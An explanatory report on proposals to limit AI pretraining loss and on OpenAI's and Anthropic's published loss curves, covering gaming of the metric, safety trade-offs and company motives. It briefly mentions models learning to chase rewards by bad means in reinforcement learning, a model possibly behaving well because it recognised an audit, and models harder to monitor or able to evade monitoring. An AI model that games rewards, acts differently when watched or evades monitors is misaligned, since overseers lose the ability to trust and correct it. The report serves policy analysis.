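Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A ban on training models to a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 while their loss stayed at 0.279.

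Ivanov's experiment suggests that a cap on pretraining loss might slow progress by about half at most. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at equal loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The estimate may not hold for closed developers, especially if a cap led them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The objection that a cap would miss much of the progress is strongest against a rule based on loss alone, whereas Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements".

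Kaplan also argues that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Smaller distortions would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trained a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to give 1 percent of the tokens in the test set a probability of one in a million. Its loss would rise from 0.76 to about 0.89, close to o3's, even if later training restored everything customers cared about.

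A developer could use subtler tricks than this. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors who can read the training code to catch the worst cases.

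The remaining objection is that a limit could make models more dangerous. Developers that could not improve their base models would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller ones, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. Kaplan offers new data on four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. In an automated audit, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

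Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Pachocki's opposing concern is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but replies that better pretraining also improves the models developers use as monitors. Neither company has published data that would show which danger is greater.

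A limit could also change how developers handle efficiency innovations. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding better training methods but couldn't fully use them under the limit. A developer would then have a growing stock of unused methods, which employees could leak or rivals could steal. If the limit ended, using these methods could produce a jump in capability. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, but they would prefer to limit research on better pretraining as well.

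### What the companies kept back

Neither curve shows how the company lowered its loss. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between June and November, but readers cannot tell whether a better optimizer, cleaner data, a new architecture or a larger model was responsible. The companies do not credit a source for any of the improvements in their posts, so readers could not tell a gain from a DeepSeek paper apart from one that came from Anthropic's own research.

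The curves alone do not measure efficiency, because a developer can lower its loss with better methods or with more computation. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. If loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 between two models trained with the same number of FLOP, better methods or data explain the whole change, but if the second model used ten times as many, the developer's methods may not have improved at all. OpenAI did not publish the compute figures that would distinguish these cases. Anthropic's curve is somewhat more informative because the company disclosed on the same day that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not give figures for individual models.

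Competitors still learn something useful from the published losses. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model, or at least have equally good ones, and that OpenAI got its gains from later training. The losses of the three Sonnet models suggest the same about Anthropic. Before these figures were published, a rival deciding how to divide its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning would have had to guess where the gains came from.

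A month earlier, in early November, Anthropic had redacted much of METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no private information but strongly suspected that the redacted parts contained the same kind of loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December something it had considered too sensitive a month before, and the main public change in between was that OpenAI had published its own figures.

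### Safety, reputation and influence

Both companies say they published to help coordinate slower development, which both had already supported. Pachocki called for an industry slowdown in early September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The same day, according to 机器之心, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pauses like these cost money, so they are better evidence of a safety motive than the published loss curves are, although outsiders can't check how much work stopped.

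Reciprocal disclosure fits this motive. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports Pachocki as saying that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. Developers that share this concern need to know where their rivals stand, and each is more likely to reveal its position if the others do.

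Reputation probably mattered too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI for sharing and wrote, "More than Anthropic did!" On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why loss was a poor measure, and Kaplan's post did both. Silence about loss would have been awkward for Anthropic because it had presented itself as a leader in this kind of openness. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, an undated Anthropic post, reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute.

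The figures also made both companies look good to investors and recruits by showing that they had stronger models than the public could buy. Kaplan's comparison puts Fable 5.2 three points above GPT-6.2 Astra, though Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models only in their public ones. OpenAI had its own reason to appear responsible. The Rupture Brief notes that California's attorney general had sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

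The choice of measure could affect which company a future rule restricts first. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a limit on loss per token would make them look closer to the threshold than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that correcting for the difference in tokens was easy. Anthropic prefers a combination of measures that includes capability scores, AI's contribution to research and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. It already collects most of these, so it could easily follow rules based on them. Each proposal suits the company that made it but also has a serious technical argument behind it, and the published figures don't show which mattered more to each company.

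The companies' future behaviour would be better evidence of why they publish. A company that mainly wants coordination should keep publishing when its loss stops falling or a rival pulls ahead, and should let an outside group test its base models on shared text. Kaplan's post supports embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to employees'), and both companies have promised to admit them. These evaluators could run the test without publishing any training methods.

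### Have other developers followed?

By 7 December, no comparable curve from Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer was publicly known, although Mowshowitz and others had called on Google to publish one. Only two weeks had passed since OpenAI's post, and Anthropic had taken most of that time to reply. But Anthropic was also the rival most likely to reply, since its chief executive had already called for a slower pace and OpenAI's post linked to his essay. A developer that opposes limits would gain less by replying and would reveal the same information. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki called agreement on a stopping point "a hard coordination problem" (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point*) and considered coordination between countries more important than coordination within the industry.

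When a developer releases a base model's weights, outsiders can calculate its loss on any text they choose without waiting for the developer to publish it. Ivanov did this for models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, leaving out DeepSeek's V4 Pro only because it did not fit on the available machine. Ivanov used the same text for every model and corrected for their tokenizers, so the models' absolute losses can be compared, unlike those published by OpenAI and Anthropic.
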